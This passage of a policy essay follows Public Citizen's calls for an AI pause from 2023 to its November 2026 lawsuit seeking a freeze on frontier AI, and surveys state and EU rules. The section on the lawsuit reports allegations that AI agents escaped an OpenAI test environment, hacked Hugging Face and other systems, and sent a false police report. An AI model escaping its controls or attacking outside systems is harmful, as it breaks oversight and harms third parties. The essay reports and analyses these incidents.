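The best reply is that a pause could be useful without reaching every laptop. Most people use AI through a few large companies, which need enormous facilities to run it. Claypool and Hunt cite an estimate that Google's parent company would need to spend $9 billion to offer a chatbot at the scale of its search engine. A government can find and stop an operation of that size, so a pause could work against harms that depend on big companies, such as the collection of users' secrets or chatbots in apps for teenagers. It would do much less about fraud and propaganda, two of the threats at the top of the report's list, because criminals can use downloaded models without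 waiting for a company to release a product.

A pause with no end date could also become a ban. "Sorry in Advance!" gives Congress no way to tell when safeguards have become "meaningful", and Congress might pass none at all. Opponents of the technology would have a reason to block any bill, because the pause would continue without one. Companies could not sell until rules existed, so they might lobby for rules instead of against them, and it is unclear which side would win.

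A fixed end date also has a weakness, because the pause can end before anyone has done the work. The Future of Life Institute conceded that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which it lists among its open letters, sets no date. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Those conditions are vague too, but Claypool and Hunt had also asked, two years earlier, for a pause that would end when conditions were met. Neither group proposed a halt that would expire after a set term unless legislators renewed it, though that would avoid the worst weaknesses of both designs.

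A pause would also delay the technology's benefits. Claypool and Hunt allow that AI may raise productivity, save energy and help scientists track climate change, but they never weigh those gains against the harms. Public Citizen did address the trade-off in a separate set of recommendations, where it asserts that what is lost through delay "does not compare to the grave risks, many of which may not be remediable". It reasons that society can still get the benefits later but can't undo some kinds of damage.

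This argument works for a suicide, which is permanent, but less well for a biased picture or a wrong answer about a vacuum cleaner, which a company can correct. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance when a patient dies before a useful tool arrives. A wider halt needs a stronger justification. FLI's pause would have let people keep using the AI they already had, while a withdrawal of chatbots would have taken away a tool that millions of people had chosen to use.

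Critics also feared that rivals would catch up. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, on spinellis.gr, argued that setting the line at GPT-4 mainly held back OpenAI and gave time to competitors, some of whose staff had signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up and that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Claypool and Hunt can't use the six-month argument because their pause has no fixed length. They name Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as competitors in the race but don't discuss what those companies would do during an American pause.

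"Sorry in Advance!" could give a better answer than FLI did. A rule about what companies may sell in the United States binds foreign sellers too, just as imported cars must meet American safety standards. American firms could still lose customers abroad, though. A freeze on new products alone would also protect OpenAI and Microsoft, whose chatbots were already out, from new competitors at home, an awkward result for a report that devotes part of a chapter to the power of big technology companies.

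The remaining objection is that a pause is unnecessary if officials enforce existing law. Fraud, defamation and discrimination are illegal whatever tool someone uses. The executive committee of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, made the general point in a statement that more than 250 members of its community signed: "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future". Claypool and Hunt review only rules written for AI, so they don't test this possibility, though they cite the Federal Trade Commission's warnings to companies about deceptive uses of the technology. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the commission to use its existing powers to halt new commercial releases of GPT, so current law might also have been a way to get a pause.

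The reply is that most of this law applies only after the damage is done. A victim has to find the culprit, prove the harm and pay a lawyer, and a fabricated accusation may have spread long before a court hears about it. Claypool and Hunt also point out that little existing regulation limited what companies could do with the intimate details people tell a chatbot. These are good arguments for new rules and for testing before release, but they don't justify making every generative AI product wait for the same set of rules, because a therapy bot and a tool for drafting sales emails carry very different risks.

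Public Citizen comes close to accepting this in its recommendations. It calls for strict rules "with or without a moratorium", including approval by the Food and Drug Administration before consumer health tools go on sale. It also calls for an agency that could require a licence before a company trains or deploys a large language model. Licensing would supply much of what "Sorry in Advance!" lacks, because an agency would enforce the pause and the pause would end for each product when its licence was granted.

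## From a pause to a lawsuit: Public Citizen's demands, 2023 to 2026

Public Citizen restated its demand for a pause several times in 2023, and the terms kept changing. On 27 April, nine days after publishing the report, it held a conference called "Hit Pause on A.I." Representative Ted Lieu took part, as did a speaker from the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Claypool and Hunt had not mentioned in the report.

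In a petition launched in early May, Public Citizen told five companies to "stop right now" and cited catastrophic risk, which Claypool and Hunt had mostly set aside in their report. Since they doubted that companies would restrain themselves, the petition makes more sense as a way to recruit supporters than as a plan to stop the companies.

Robert Weissman, the group's president, stated the call for a pause most clearly on 4 May. The White House had just announced $140 million for seven research institutes and a commitment by leading developers to take part in a public evaluation of their systems. Common Dreams reported that Weissman called this a useful step but wanted Congress to legislate "a moratorium on the deployment of new generative AI technologies" until there was a robust regulatory framework.

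That clarified much of what the report had left vague. Congress would impose the halt, companies could keep training models, and the word "new" suggests that ChatGPT could stay online. It also partly answers Nader's complaint, made six weeks later, that Claypool hadn't explained how to bring about a pause. But the halt depended on Congress, which had not yet written any safeguards. If Congress could agree to stop the whole industry from releasing products, it could probably also agree on some of the safeguards the industry was supposed to wait for.

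In August, in comments to the President's science advisers, Public Citizen asked for a pause on development as well. This was a much bigger demand because it would have stopped companies from training new models even if they did not release them.

### An agency with 2,500 staff

Public Citizen's regulatory recommendations have the same wide scope, calling for an "extended pause on further development and deployment". They probably date from 2023 or early 2024, because they borrow civil rights protections from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that legislators replaced with a new draft in April 2024. Public Citizen still gave mostly the same reasons for a pause as in the report, arguing that the "definite risks" were enough to justify it and mentioning "extraordinary but more speculative risks" only in passing.

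With or without a moratorium, the new licensing agency would have at least 2,500 full-time employees, about twice as many as the Federal Trade Commission had. It would license large language models and AI systems that govern critical infrastructure, and it could revoke licences and impose large fines. States could still enforce their own rules, and people harmed by a violation could sue.

A licence to train a model is harder to design than a licence to sell one, because officials can't test a model before it is trained. They would have to judge the developer's plans for how much computation to use, how to secure the model and which results would make it stop training. Licensing also tends to favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Public Citizen seems to have seen this problem, since it also wanted to bar dominant technology firms from buying AI start-ups.

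Some of the other terms were nearly as drastic as a pause. Public Citizen would prohibit generative AI tools from collecting data on anyone under 18. A chatbot has to receive what its users type, so this rule, read strictly, would bar minors from using chatbots, though the group may have meant only that companies shouldn't keep the data.

### One product at a time

Congress created neither the moratorium nor the agency. Public Citizen also pursued narrower rules, which a legislature can pass without deciding what to do about the technology as a whole. It wanted a ban on deepfakes in political advocacy and kept a tracker of state laws on deepfakes in elections. Claypool's later work on human-like chatbots fits another recommendation, that AI tools should never present themselves as people in commercial transactions.

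In November 2025 Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, which makes realistic videos from typed descriptions and had been available as an iPhone app for more than a month. J.B. Branch, the group's technology advocate, wrote to the company about a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushing unsafe products to market, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Watchdog group Public Citizen demands OpenAI withdraw AI video app Sora*. Branch mainly worried that people would no longer be able to trust what they saw, especially in politics, where the first video to circulate may be the one people remember. OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

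The dispute over Sora bears on the argument that a company can quickly repair an online product for everyone, because repairs after release evidently worked best for people with lawyers or a union. OpenAI made changes within weeks. It reached an agreement with Martin Luther King Jr.'s family on 16 October and another with the actor Bryan Cranston, talent agencies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA four days later. "That's all well and good if you're famous," Branch said. Meanwhile, the news outlet 404 Media had reported many Sora videos showing women being strangled.

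Branch also complained that OpenAI was "willing to release something and apologize afterwards". Snapchat had apologised in advance, in the notice that gave the 2023 report its title.

The demand about Sora was much easier to carry out than the pause Public Citizen called for in 2023. It applied to one company and one product, and OpenAI could have complied the same day. But like the petition, it had no legal force.

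By the time Branch submitted testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services on 10 December 2025, "moratorium" in Washington had come to mean a pause on enforcing state AI laws, nearly the opposite of the pause on generative AI that Public Citizen had called for. Republicans had proposed such a moratorium, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July, and supporters then failed to get similar language into a defence bill. Branch also warned of a leaked draft order that would have the Justice Department challenge state laws. President Trump signed an order to that effect the next day.

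Branch, who wrote the Sora letter, was now defending existing rules as well as asking for new ones. Branch wanted a federal "floor" of protection that states could build on, and wrote that Americans "are not asking for a pause on accountability". The testimony also cites a poll in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development, but the poll dates from August 2023, more than two years before the hearing.

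### The suit of November 2026

Public Citizen's language hardened in 2026. After OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning about AI, the group replied in August with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. In the rest of the headline, it accused the companies of "fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards". In September, after OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, the group published *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*, calling for a step that, unlike a moratorium, needs no new statute.

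On 12 November Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. Its co-plaintiffs were three other nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for the four groups.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with events that happened after Claypool and Hunt wrote their report. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, escaped a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI found out days later. The plaintiffs add that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian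 government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties ask a judge to stop a business practice that is unfair or that breaks some other law. The plaintiffs name five such practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
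- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Hacking is already a crime, but no statute forbids developing a machine as clever as a person. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal idea that lawyers have used against polluters and makers of lead paint. It covers harm to public health and interference with property, and *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the property here includes computer systems.

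A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. Their argument has precedent, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023 in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. The groups will still have to show that they spent the money on their ordinary mission and not on preparing the lawsuit.

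Hetzscholdt (2026), a commentator, gives the most detailed account of the order the nonprofits want in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced ones as of 12 November 2026, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* (2026) describes the aim as a freeze until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place, which is close to the condition Claypool and Hunt set in 2023.

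The freeze itself is much closer to the Future of Life Institute's. Public Citizen and its allies set the limit at the strongest systems of the day, as the institute did with GPT-4, and they apparently leave existing products alone too. Even if they won everything they asked for, the lawsuit would do little about most of the harms that the report put first. ChatGPT could still invent accusations against real people, and criminals could still clone voices with today's tools.

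Public Citizen's reasons have changed as much as its remedy. In 2023 the group wanted to turn attention from the end of the world to ordinary damage, but its complaint now includes a warning about the deaths of "literally every human being on the planet". The full title of *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the systems as ones that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". The technology has changed too, and some of what looked speculative in April 2023 had happened by the autumn of 2026.

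### How strong is the case?

The evidence for the cyberattacks is good. OpenAI acknowledged the July incident, and Hugging Face, the platform its agents attacked, published its own findings, as Hetzscholdt notes. The evidence for the larger catastrophe consists partly of executives' remarks, which vary in weight. In 2015, Altman said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world," then joked about the great companies people would build in the meantime. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, which is one person's guess. Such remarks are better evidence that the companies knew of a danger than of its size.

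Anthropic's registration statement for selling shares is more telling. According to the complaint, the company wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so this isn't a forecast. But if insurers couldn't cover the damage, the public would bear much of it, and a consumer group has good reason to object to that.

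Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs confuse not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. He argues that nobody can predict with complete certainty how an aircraft or a medicine will behave, yet people use both because others assess and monitor the risks. His logical point is fair, but the comparison also helps the plaintiffs, because public agencies decide when the risk from an aircraft or a medicine is low enough, and most AI models have nothing comparable.

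Winning the order may be harder than winning the argument about danger. A judge would have to define "more capable", which is difficult because a model could score lower on most tests and still be better at hacking. Margaret Mitchell raised the same problem of definition about the Future of Life Institute's letter. The judge would then have to supervise research at five companies. California courts can also decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and the defendants will probably ask the court to decline this one. Even a complete victory would bind only the five companies, not their competitors in China.

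Within a week of the nonprofits' suit, the State of California sued OpenAI alone. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state accused the company of deceptive safety claims as well as dangerous development. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same unfair competition law as the nonprofits' suit. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face resulted from OpenAI's choice to test models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew they were dangerous. It dismisses talk of "rogue" machines as science fiction.

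That is much the same argument Claypool and Hunt made in 2023, when they blamed corporations more than the technology. It is also easier to prove, because the state has to show that one company was careless, while the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that no company can develop stronger models safely.

In September, Florida had also asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight more states sued the company in October, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Those eight want an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

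Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

### Executives who also want to slow down

The companies' own leaders had been asking for something similar. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace AI development, and lawmakers responded by demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). Swenson reports that other chief executives supported a slowdown to let safety measures catch up.

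OpenAI went further and stopped training its most capable models. After Florida's September filing, a spokesperson said that training would not resume until more safeguards were in place. OpenAI later said the pause had lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company itself decided when to stop, which safeguards were enough and when to start again. Public Citizen had argued since 2023 that self-regulation was not sufficient, so an eleven-day voluntary pause was unlikely to have satisfied it.

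The charge of hypocrisy in the August headline is about conduct and leaves open whether the warnings are true. In the lawsuit, Public Citizen and its allies use the warnings as evidence, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." This is a sensible way to treat them. An executive may exaggerate a danger to make a product sound powerful, or may believe in the danger and still lobby against a rule that would cost money. In both cases, the lobbying is a good reason to doubt the executive's promises of restraint.

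A more generous explanation of why the companies warn but don't stop is that each may fear losing customers to the others if it slows down alone. Agreeing to slow down together carries legal risk, and another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally doing so. A court order binding all five defendants would ease both problems, since obeying a judge is not collusion. An executive who sincerely wanted a slowdown might welcome at least part of what the nonprofits are asking for.

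### Whether the safeguards now exist

To end the pause Claypool and Hunt proposed, "meaningful" safeguards would at least have to bind companies and cover the main harms. No U.S. federal law comes close to meeting that standard. Congress has passed the Take It Down Act but has not regulated AI generally. That could change now that Democrats have won back control of Congress.

A White House process for approving new models is the nearest thing to the licensing that Public Citizen wanted. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* reports that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access. So the government can hold back a model, one of the powers that Claypool and Hunt asked for. But the administration has published almost no details of the process, so companies can't know what standard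 they must meet and the public can't tell whether the standard is any good. And because the administration set the process up without legislation, the next president could drop it.

Several states have binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Another California law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI tried to have that law suspended and lost in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Connecticut passed a law in May that covers AI companions, hiring tools and whistleblowers at the leading developers.

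These laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and some of the stricter ones are being challenged. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that in April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI Act, arguing that the act "compels discrimination". Colorado has since replaced the act with a law that is substantially lighter for companies. In June, the state's attorney general still had to write rules before the new law could be enforced, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration*.

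The European Union has a better claim to have met the condition. Its AI Act, a draft when the report came out, became law in 2024. Since August 2025, the act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine these companies in August 2026. But in November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses.

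That is probably enough for Europe if "meaningful" is read modestly. It falls short of what Public Citizen recommended, because the act doesn't require developers to get a licence before training a general-purpose model. Its reach is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny notes that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, but legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to those incidents.
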